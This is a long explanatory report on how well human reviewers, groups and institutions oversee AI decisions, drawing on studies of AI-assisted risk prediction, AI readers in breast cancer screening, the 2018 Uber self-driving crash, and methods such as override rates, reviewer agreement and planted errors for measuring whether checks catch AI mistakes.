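Evidence that double checks reduce errors on real wards is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, but only three were of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

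*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article by researchers who question mandatory double checks, reports that errors, deaths in hospital and lengths of stay did not increase after these checks ended for high-risk medicines. The data covered 4,417 children over 40 months. This suggests that the checks had little effect, but fatal medication errors are so rare that a change in their number could go unnoticed in a group of that size.

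### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

The experiments on monitoring and medicines mostly kept people apart or gave them a narrow task. In an office, two caseworkers who disagree will probably talk. Discussion might help, because one can point to a document the other overlooked, but it also gives the AI's answer another way to influence the result.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. The participants, all online workers, read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a risk assessment program that several US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to reach a unanimous answer. Each correct answer earned a small bonus.

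Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But groups followed the program more often, in 73% of cases compared with 60% for individuals. They accepted more of its wrong answers (68% compared with 53%) and rejected fewer of its right ones (24% compared with 37%).

In the terms used for the benefits office, discussion lowered the detection rate from 47% to 32% and the rate of wrong overrides from 37% to 24%. This is a little like the effect of requiring both reviewers to agree before they override, but the groups were much less selective than two independent people would have been. If discussion reduced the invented office's two rates in the same proportions, about 419 claims would end up wrong, compared with 390 for one caseworker and 324 for two who override only when they independently agree.

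Judging from the chat logs, the program seems to have gained influence through the way groups talked. Some groups began by saying whether they agreed with it, and some members repeated its prediction so that others would not forget it. When people could not agree, they sometimes used the program's prediction to decide. One participant wrote, "I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." An office could prevent this by having caseworkers record separate answers before they talk, and by choosing a tiebreaker other than the AI whose output they are checking.

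Groups sometimes rejected the program's advice, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals. Chiang and colleagues suspect that one confident member could persuade the rest. Groups were also about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, at 56.9% and 58.7%, whereas individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other two main fairness measures, but this result suggests that a second person could make decisions more even-handed without making them more accurate overall.

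A more varied group is not an easy remedy for over-reliance. The researchers compared groups whose members had judged defendants differently beforehand with more uniform groups. The varied groups followed the program in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the uniform groups, but were not detectably more accurate. Only 13 groups counted as varied, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

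The task was also unusually hard. The program was right on only 56.7% of the experiment's cases, and people in a pilot study who judged the same cases without it were right on 47.5%. Group members therefore had little knowledge to share. Two caseworkers who know the income rules and can check the payslip when they disagree may gain more from discussion.

Whether the AI gives reasons may matter as well. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people made moral choices after seeing answers that contradicted their own. An AI that gave reasons led them to conform about as often as a human majority did, while an AI that gave only answers had little influence. The participants decided individually, but an AI that writes a persuasive paragraph could influence a pair of caseworkers as much as several extra colleagues would.

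Designers have tried to use AI to make groups disagree more. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) presents a system that acts as a devil's advocate in group decisions, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) is also about using such agents to challenge social influence. Like any addition to a single reviewer, such a system would help only if it raised more doubts about wrong outputs than about correct ones.

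An office could add another AI instead of another person. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave individuals advice from one, three or five AI advisers. When participants predicted people's incomes, three advisers raised their accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7%, while five were not significantly better than one. On a dating task, three advisers raised median accuracy from 64% to 68%. Some participants said they changed their answer when all three advisers disagreed with them, which is reasonable only if the AIs make different mistakes.

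### Students, simple tasks and long shifts

Most of the loafing experiments paired students who met that day and never had to work together again, so they couldn't reproduce the relationships between colleagues. A caseworker may know that her colleague often misses handwritten corrections, and compensate by looking for them. She may also trust a friend too much or hesitate to contradict a senior colleague.

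The tasks were also simple. In the chemical plant task, participants needed only two clicks to find out whether the system was right, and both had the same information and skills, so the design left a second person little to add. On a complicated housing claim, one caseworker might know the tenancy rules and the other might recognise a forged contract. Experiments in which both people know the same things can't measure the benefit of combining different knowledge, which could be larger than any effect in these results.

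Laboratory conditions could also hide some of the loafing, because participants know that researchers are watching and may try harder than they would at work. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, researchers on the robot experiment say that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long shifts with routine tasks and little feedback. Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation and wants to test the effect on skilled workers in real workplaces.

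The error rates were artificial as well. The nurses had 640 opportunities to catch an error in 1,160 doses, and the chemical plant's system never failed. The AI in the invented office is wrong on one claim in 20. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, the nurse trial's detection rates for both single reviewers and pairs may be too high for that office. The experiments are better evidence that loafing happens than of how many errors it would cause elsewhere.

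### A second look or more claims

The office also has to compare the second caseworker with other uses of the same time. Suppose it can pay for only 2,000 reviews. It can have one caseworker review each of the 2,000 least certain claims, which leaves 323 wrong decisions. Alternatively, it can have two caseworkers review each of 1,000 of those claims, with either able to override. If the errors are evenly spread, this leaves 386 wrong decisions, even if the two work independently.

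Reviewing 1,000 claims twice would catch as many errors as reviewing all 2,000 once only if those 1,000 contained at least 246 of the 350 errors. If the second caseworker brought only half of the predicted gain, as in the nurse trial, the 1,000 claims would have to contain about 285. A router would need to be very good at ranking claims to achieve this, so the office should give every doubtful claim one careful review before it gives any of them two.

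Suppose the office then receives money for another 2,000 reviews. If it used them on a random part of the claims it had not yet reviewed, caseworkers would correct about 22 errors and create 39, raising the total number of wrong decisions from 323 to about 340. Reviewing the doubtful claims a second time would reduce the total to 271 if the caseworkers were independent, or to about 313 if the second person caught only half of the predicted extra errors. In the latter case, 200 hours of work would prevent only ten wrong decisions, which would be worthwhile only if the decisions concerned something as serious as a family's housing.

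## Arranging a team of reviewers

A second caseworker who does the same job as the first often adds little, but public services seldom organise important decisions that way. In a hospital, a junior doctor, several specialists and a consultant may all contribute to a patient's treatment. They know different things and ask one another for reasons. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) argues that such teams already provide the oversight in high-stakes public services. It also argues that rules about a "human in the loop" misdescribe the workplace, and that an organisation should find out how its team checks decisions before it adds an AI.

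### The rules a team already follows

Morgan and colleagues describe a team using a method from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people organise repeated dealings with one another. Ostrom sorted "rules in use", the rules people actually follow, written or not, into seven kinds. They govern who holds which position, how people enter and leave it, what each may do, what each knows, how several views become one decision, which outcomes are possible, and what people gain or lose from their actions.

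Position rules assign tasks and powers to roles. In a hospital, for example, doctors in training work under the supervision of consultants. Somebody also has to question the AI, and Morgan and colleagues suggest giving data scientists senior places in the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. But an NHS report they cite found that pay scales class many of these staff as administrative or clerical, and that few hold senior posts. A data scientist who notices that a model has become less accurate may therefore not be at the meeting where doctors discuss its output.

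Teams use aggregation rules to turn several opinions into one decision. In NHS hospitals, for example, every admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, whose opinion outweighs a junior's, although each professional may remain liable for their own part. The team can normally trace how it reached a decision by asking what each member contributed. But if members defer to an AI's recommendation, they may stop considering other treatments before anyone asks.

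Information rules determine what each person knows about the case. When a consultant questions a junior doctor about the reasons for a proposed treatment, the consultant learns about the patient and also finds gaps in the junior's knowledge. An AI error caused by flawed training data is harder to find through bedside questioning.

The paper is a conceptual analysis of one broad example, based mainly on published literature, and it calls for empirical research. It doesn't measure how many AI errors a team catches, but a designer can still use it to work out what a new system would disrupt. For example, if the invented benefits office lets its AI summarise every file, new caseworkers no longer get practice summarising files themselves, and their supervisor can no longer ask how they did it.

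### Juniors who don't object

A team can correct a senior member's mistake only if a junior member points it out. Morgan and colleagues warn that differences in authority can stop junior staff from sharing opinions "and even facts". Senior doctors often question juniors hard to test them, which can make the juniors reluctant to question anyone. The juniors' careers also depend partly on their seniors' assessments.

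In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents in which crew errors had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so this high share fits the idea that first officers found it hard to correct a captain. But a review of accidents leaves out the flights on which a first officer spoke up in time.

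An AI could make it even harder to object, because a junior who thinks a refusal is wrong may have to contradict both the supervisor and the AI. Suppose a junior and a senior caseworker in the invented office each catch 60% of the AI's 500 errors independently. The junior spots 120 errors that the senior misses. If the junior mentions only half of them, the pair catches 360 errors instead of 420. Separate written answers would help here too, especially if the junior explains hers first.

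### Separate judgements combined by a rule

The simplest way to use a team is to collect each reviewer's answer separately and combine the answers by a rule, such as a majority vote or an average of ratings. Reviewers then don't need to speak up and can't talk a colleague out of a correct answer. Researchers have tried this with face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person.

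Passport officers match faces every day, but people are surprisingly bad at it. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026) reports average accuracy of between 60% and 90% in laboratory tests, even though participants see the photographs side by side, often without a time limit. Some people score close to chance and others very highly. Training courses improve performance by about 6% or not at all.

*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) simulated recruiting a unit to detect fraudulent passport applications. The researchers gave 114 students a set of screening tests and then a realistic passport task. Choosing the people with the best test scores improved accuracy by only 7%. Statistically combining several people's answers improved it more.

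According to *Let's talk about faces*, Dowsett and Burton found that working in a pair improved performance only for people who did poorly on their own. An office that pairs its two best caseworkers may therefore gain little. If it pairs a strong caseworker with a weak one, it has to make sure the weaker one doesn't win disagreements by being more senior.

Some of the gain from combining answers may not depend on having several people. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that combining repeated decisions by the same observer also improved accuracy. A caseworker who makes a careless mistake on a claim may get it right when she sees it again next week. But if she misunderstands the income rules, she will get it wrong both times, and only a different person can catch the error.

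Pairing a reviewer with software may also work better than pairing two reviewers. In a 2018 study of forensic face examiners by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. A shopping centre that must have two people verify a biometric match under the AI Act should therefore test how well each person performs alone and with the software.

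A voting rule counts reviewers' answers but not their reasons. If one of three caseworkers recognises a tenancy contract as a forgery and the other two see nothing odd, they vote two to one to pay the claim, even though a minute's conversation could have changed both of the other votes.

### Two readers and a meeting

Breast screening programmes combine separate judgements with discussion on a scale that few other team checks reach. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case at a consensus conference with a head radiologist and sometimes other colleagues. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests.

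*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this process without AI. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 111 had their scans referred to the conference, 38 were recalled, and just under six had cancer. Either reader can refer a scan, so the programme finds cancers that one of them would miss. Only the conference can order a recall, which spares about two-thirds of the women referred an unnecessary one.

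The details vary by country and even by hospital. In the UK, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. Some UK centres hold a meeting, called arbitration, only when the readers disagree, while others arbitrate every proposed recall.

Three large European studies used AI at different points in this process. MASAI, a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden, used it to decide how many radiologists read each case. One radiologist read cases with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who could call for a consensus discussion, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

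*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that the MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with ordinary double reading, while the reading workload fell by 44.2%. The trial's final results, from January 2026, concern interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

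The difference could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. MASAI changed the number of readers and gave them the AI's marks at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that a programme can keep the second reader for doubtful cases only, without finding fewer cancers.

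PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept both readers and the conference. The AI labelled some mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also acted as a safety net after the radiologist had read the images. If she called a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Across 461,818 women, screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar share of women. But the radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for who read the images and how suspicious the AI rated them, which protects against bias less well than random assignment. Vara, which makes the AI, took part in the research.

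The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 cases that the AI had labelled normal to the conference. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls for each cancer found.

### Cases that only the AI flagged

In PRAIM, an AI flag alone could not send a case to the consensus conference unless a radiologist accepted it. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, treated the AI as an independent reader and sent its flags straight to the consensus discussion. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancer detections, which met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. A later analysis examined how the discussion treated flags from different sources.

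| Who flagged the mammogram | Share the meeting recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that meeting participants recalled women flagged by both radiologists about 12 times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the recalled women, those with an AI flag were almost nine times as likely to have cancer. The researchers concluded that the participants may have trusted the AI too little and missed cancers as a result.

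Their other explanation is that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a person. A meeting that recalls only the clearest of these cases will find cancer in a large share of those it recalls, even if most of the rest are harmless. Deciding between the two explanations requires following the women the meeting did not recall, and the analysis was done too early for that.

Two other studies allow a rough comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. Cases sent to the consensus conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. In the UK's GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers looked again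 at 1,345 cases that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer.

| Study | Share of the AI's extra cases recalled | Share of those recalled with cancer | Cancers per 100 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |
| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |

The German conference recalled about four times the share of these cases that the other two groups did, but found only slightly more cancers per case. That difference in cancers found would probably be bigger if the Swedish and British readers had been dismissing many cancers that a recall would have found. The comparison weakens the charge of mistrust but doesn't refute it, because the studies used different software, thresholds and populations, and the German figure is based on ten cancers.

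Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs drawn from 22 professional readers discussed the case and decided. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening, follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked.

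Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that only came to light later, between rounds or at the next screening. Two human readers had flagged about a seventh. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. It rejected about 75% of these early finds when the AI was a reader and about 59% when both readers were human. In the end, sensitivity for all cancers was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. (Both figures are low because they count cancers that no reader could have been expected to see.)

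The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had or later developed cancer. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), who are Google staff, say the panels "mistakenly overruled" correct decisions, and call for more trust and better explanations. But the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. If a panel found nothing wrong with the marked tissue in one of those 36 cases, it judged that tissue correctly.

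In 44 of the other cases, the AI had found the cancer, though in 20 of them it had also marked other areas. Better explanations might have kept arbitration from rejecting some of these cancers. But arbitration also cleared roughly 3,900 healthy women whom the AI or the human reader had flagged for recall, about 33 for every cancer it rejected. Accepting every AI flag would have led to many more unnecessary tests.

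It's worth testing the effect before hiding from the meeting whether an alarm came from a colleague or the AI, even if hiding it seems fairer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a small study with four second readers, the readers corrected 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a person or an AI had read the images first, and 13.6% when they didn't. They also dismissed 13 correct AI findings. Knowing the source seems to help readers look for typical machine errors, such as harmless calcium deposits marked as suspicious.

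Arbitration meetings take time, which offsets some of the time AI saves. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI cut the number of human screen readings by 46%, after allowing for cases it couldn't process, but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. The researchers still estimated that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A companion study of five screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), estimated a saving of 32%.

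The invented office would not save time in the same way. A second caseworker would need 140 hours to settle the 1,400 monthly disagreements between caseworkers and the AI, while a ten-minute meeting of three people on each would take 700 hours of staff time. Just 400 meetings would use up the 200 hours the office has, so it should reserve them for claims where people are likely to know different things, such as a disputed tenancy.

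England has launched a larger trial of AI in breast screening, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its results may settle some questions about how readers and AI should share the work. They will apply less to offices that have no agreed test, like a biopsy, to show afterwards who was right.

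### Dividing the work

Both voting and meetings have several people judge the same case. A team can also give its members different things to look at.

| Role in the invented office | What the person examines | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | One claim and its documents | Change that decision |
| Pattern watcher | Refusal rates, overrides, complaints and appeals | Report a fault and ask for an investigation |
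| Duty manager | Reports from both, and the cost of stopping | Suspend all or part of the system |

Suppose a large local employer changes the layout of its payslips, and the software starts to misread them. The AI wrongly refuses 30 claims that month. Six caseworkers each review five of these refusals and correct three. None of them has much reason to think that three misread payslips are unusual, but a pattern watcher who reads the month's overrides sees 18 corrections involving the same employer. She can have someone reopen the remaining 12 refusals, and the developers can fix the software before it causes more wrongful refusals.

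Hospitals have had faults of this kind. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor with one X-ray and one prediction can hardly discover this, but someone who compares results between hospitals can. Xi and Golden report that when Google ran its breast screening system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the researchers found that current images differed from the historical ones. The researchers monitored how often the system recommended a recall and adjusted its threshold.

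The pattern watcher depends on what the case reviewers write down. If the override form offers only "AI incorrect", the 18 corrections look unrelated. If the reviewers fix the misread figure without recording an override, she never sees the corrections.

The power to suspend the system is the hardest to make effective. If the invented office switches off its AI, its caseworkers have time for only 2,000 claims a month, and 8,000 claimants wait for their money. A manager who knows this will hesitate to switch it off even when the evidence for doing so is good. The office should therefore make smaller stops possible, such as holding refusals while payments continue, or sending only the one employer's claims to caseworkers. It should also decide in advance what evidence triggers each stop, so that the person who reports a problem doesn't have to argue with the person whose targets will suffer.

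Researchers have tested divided roles less than either of the other arrangements. The breast screening studies measure the whole process from image to diagnosis, but no comparable trial has isolated the effect of adding a reviewer who watches for patterns or a manager with the power to stop the system.

### Moving oversight to institutions

Some scholars want to go further and stop relying on the individual reviewer as the main protection. Ben Green made this case about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require such oversight and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

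Green's alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision before adopting it. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that this oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the justification and could refuse permission. The invented office would therefore have to explain why it wanted caseworkers to check its improved AI when their review adds errors.

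In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux keeps human overseers but plans for their failures. He applies a principle from democratic government, which limits officials' power because some of them will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Under his proposal, overseers should give reasons, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers, and their work should be transparent and open to challenge in court.

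Laux also distinguishes people whose action is needed to make a decision from people who can correct a decision the AI has already made. A caseworker who must sign each refusal is in the first group, and someone who rereads closed claims is in the second. An office could, for example, rotate the rereaders every six months so that they don't become attached to defending earlier decisions.

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would reduce the individual reviewer's role the most. According to a January 2026 summary in The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. In the near term, he wants hospitals to give them clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether a system is safe with minimal clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples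 once it is in use.

Price reasons that the hospitals with the fewest specialists would benefit most from AI but are the least able to supervise it. A system that is safe only when an expert checks every answer is therefore of little use to them. But Price's conclusion depends on whether the system can pass such a test, and the failed pneumonia algorithm shows how a good result at one hospital can mislead.

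The three proposals could lead to opposite decisions about the same system. Green's review might stop an office from using an AI that Price's tests would allow to run almost without human involvement, because the public may object to automated refusals even if they are accurate. Laux's principles would apply in either case to whoever remained responsible. In the EU, Price's approach would also conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception allows a fully automated decision.

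Moving oversight upwards can leave nobody answerable. If the office wrongly refuses a claimant, the caseworker can point to the approved system, the agency to its auditors, and the auditors to a sample that did not include the claim. Hospitals handle a similar problem by naming one responsible consultant for each patient. An office could name a person who must answer to the claimant and can reopen the case, even if that person did not cause the error.

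Institutions also cost money. Price acknowledges that testing AI locally takes expertise, infrastructure and staff that many smaller hospitals lack, so those hospitals rely on the clinicians he wants to relieve. A shared national testing body could spread the cost, but it would know less about a particular hospital's patients.

Delaying adoption for a public review can also do harm. If the invented office's AI is as accurate as its developer says, it gets 500 fewer claims wrong each month than the caseworkers do alone, so a six-month review would mean 3,000 more wrong decisions than immediate adoption. Checking that accuracy is one purpose of the review, and a short pilot under close supervision could test it while the review continues.

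An institution's distance from the case is harder to overcome. An auditor can establish that 5% of decisions are wrong without learning that a confirmation letter would reveal a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Someone has to read her file to learn that. None of the three proposals requires an organisation to abolish case review, and this distance is a good reason to keep it for decisions where such facts matter.

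### The empty passenger seat

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had put two operators in each test car until late 2017, when it switched to one. The woman behind the wheel was therefore alone, and she had been watching a television programme on her phone.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on the operator to prevent a collision. The operator looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

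A second operator might not have seen Herzberg. That person's main job had been to record the system's performance, which meant looking at a computer for part of the drive. Each operator might also have watched the road less, expecting the other to watch it. But if the second operator had been looking ahead, a shout several seconds before the impact could have been enough.

More plausibly, a colleague in the next seat would have helped by noticing the phone much earlier. The operator had looked away from the road repeatedly throughout the drive, so the colleague would have had many chances to object. This assumes the colleague was willing to object, which would have been less likely if the operator was senior or a friend.

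Uber could have discovered the operator's distraction without a second person in the car. A camera recorded the operator, but the NTSB found that managers rarely checked such recordings to see whether operators followed the rules. The board said removing the second operator had made this weak supervision more harmful. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors.

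After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each test car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

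## Testing whether the check works

Like Uber, the invented benefits office records how its reviewers work. Its software logs how long each caseworker spends on a claim and whether they change the AI's answer. But the logs don't record whether the final answer was right. To find that out, the office needs some claims for which it knows the correct answer.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it to get better results than either could alone. The office's original check meets the most demanding standard, but once the AI improves, the same caseworker with the same detection rate adds more errors than they remove. A test that measured only the detection rate would score both checks the same, so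 the office also has to measure wrong overrides.

### The override rate

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change, but it counts wrong overrides along with correct ones. A caseworker reviews 10,000 claims, of which the AI got 500 (5%) wrong, and overrides 490 (4.9%). Of those overrides, 300 correct an error and 190 are wrong, so 200 errors pass. A manager who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the caseworker finds nearly every error.

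Reviewers with very different abilities can have the same override rate.

| A reviewer who overrides 490 claims | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no wrong overrides | 490 | 0 | 10 |
| Works like the office's caseworker | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Picks claims at random | about 25 | about 465 | about 940 |

If the reviewer makes 490 overrides and catches a fraction *d* of the AI's errors, 990 − 1,000*d* claims are wrong at the end of the month. The reviewer improves on the AI only by catching more than 49% of its errors, and the team can't tell from the override rate whether the reviewer does.

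A very low override rate is more informative, because reviewers can't correct an error without overriding the AI. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. At that rate, the invented office's caseworkers would make 58 overrides a month and correct at most 12% of the AI's errors. The Polish figure is strong evidence that counsellors rarely used their discretion, but we would also need to know how often the profiles were wrong to show that counsellors let many mistakes through.

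The evidence from Spain's VioGén system is weaker. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and police officers can raise its rating. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. The invented caseworker agrees with the AI just as often and still prevents 110 wrong decisions a month, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often cite it as a sign of that. Judging the Spanish officers would require knowing which ratings they changed and what happened to the women whose ratings they kept.

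### Time per case

A very short review time can show that nobody read the file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first picked out claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Cigna said that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI and that the reviews took place after treatment.

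No doctor can examine a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is good evidence that there was no individual medical review. It doesn't measure how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule about which tests an insurer covers could be right most of the time without anyone reading the file.

A longer review time is weaker evidence of whether the check works. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each of 207 reports, with a range of one to 40 minutes. The quickest cases were mostly unambiguous, so a minimum time for every case would have wasted effort.

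Some teams saw a risk score after their initial discussion. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. When a score conflicted with the team's view, caseworkers usually discounted it, for example by saying that the tool relied too much on a family's history. They may have been right, since the tool did not use the current report, but the study had no independent measure of the correct decision. Twelve minutes of discussion is evidence that people considered the case, but it doesn't show whether they used the score well.

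Time records are more useful when the office combines them with results. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. The detection rate fell by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. An office that found a similar decline would know when to schedule breaks.

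### Agreement between reviewers

An office can also give the same claims to two caseworkers separately and count how often they agree. High agreement is weak evidence that they are catching errors. If both catch 60% of the AI's errors, wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs and make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 93.9% of claims. Two people who each overrode the same share of claims, 4.9%, at random would agree on 90.7%.

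*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (93.9 − 90.7)/(100 − 90.7), or about 0.34.

High agreement, or even a high kappa, doesn't mean that the reviewers are right. Two people who approve everything agree 100% of the time. Suppose neither caseworker can detect 150 of the AI's 500 errors, and each still catches 300 of the other 350. Agreement rises to 95.4% and kappa to about 0.51, although neither caseworker catches more errors than before.

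If caseworkers often disagree about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, the office may need a clearer rule. Until it has one, it can't fairly count either answer as an error.

### Planted errors

The office can measure the detection rate directly by putting claims with known errors into the ordinary queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way. The method is cheap, but the result can be imprecise.

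Suppose caseworkers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number of planted errors. With 40 planted errors, the margin is 15 percentage points, so the true detection rate could plausibly be between 45% and 75%. For a margin of five points, the office needs about 370 planted errors, which would take caseworkers 37 hours to review at six minutes each. The formula assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the AI's errors. If all 40 were copies of the same misread payslip, the test would measure only how well caseworkers catch that one mistake.

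The test also needs claims that the AI decided correctly, because a caseworker who overrode everything would catch every planted error. In the invented office, the benefit of the check disappears if the share of correct decisions that caseworkers override rises from 2% to just over 3%. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, the office needs about 750 claims where it has confirmed that the AI's decision was correct.

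### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have used planted errors for years. In *threat image projection*, software inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the scans of typically 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a fake. The system records hits and misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. The fakes also make threats less rare, which should help screeners stay alert.

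Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images each screener must be tested on to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of performance or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener.

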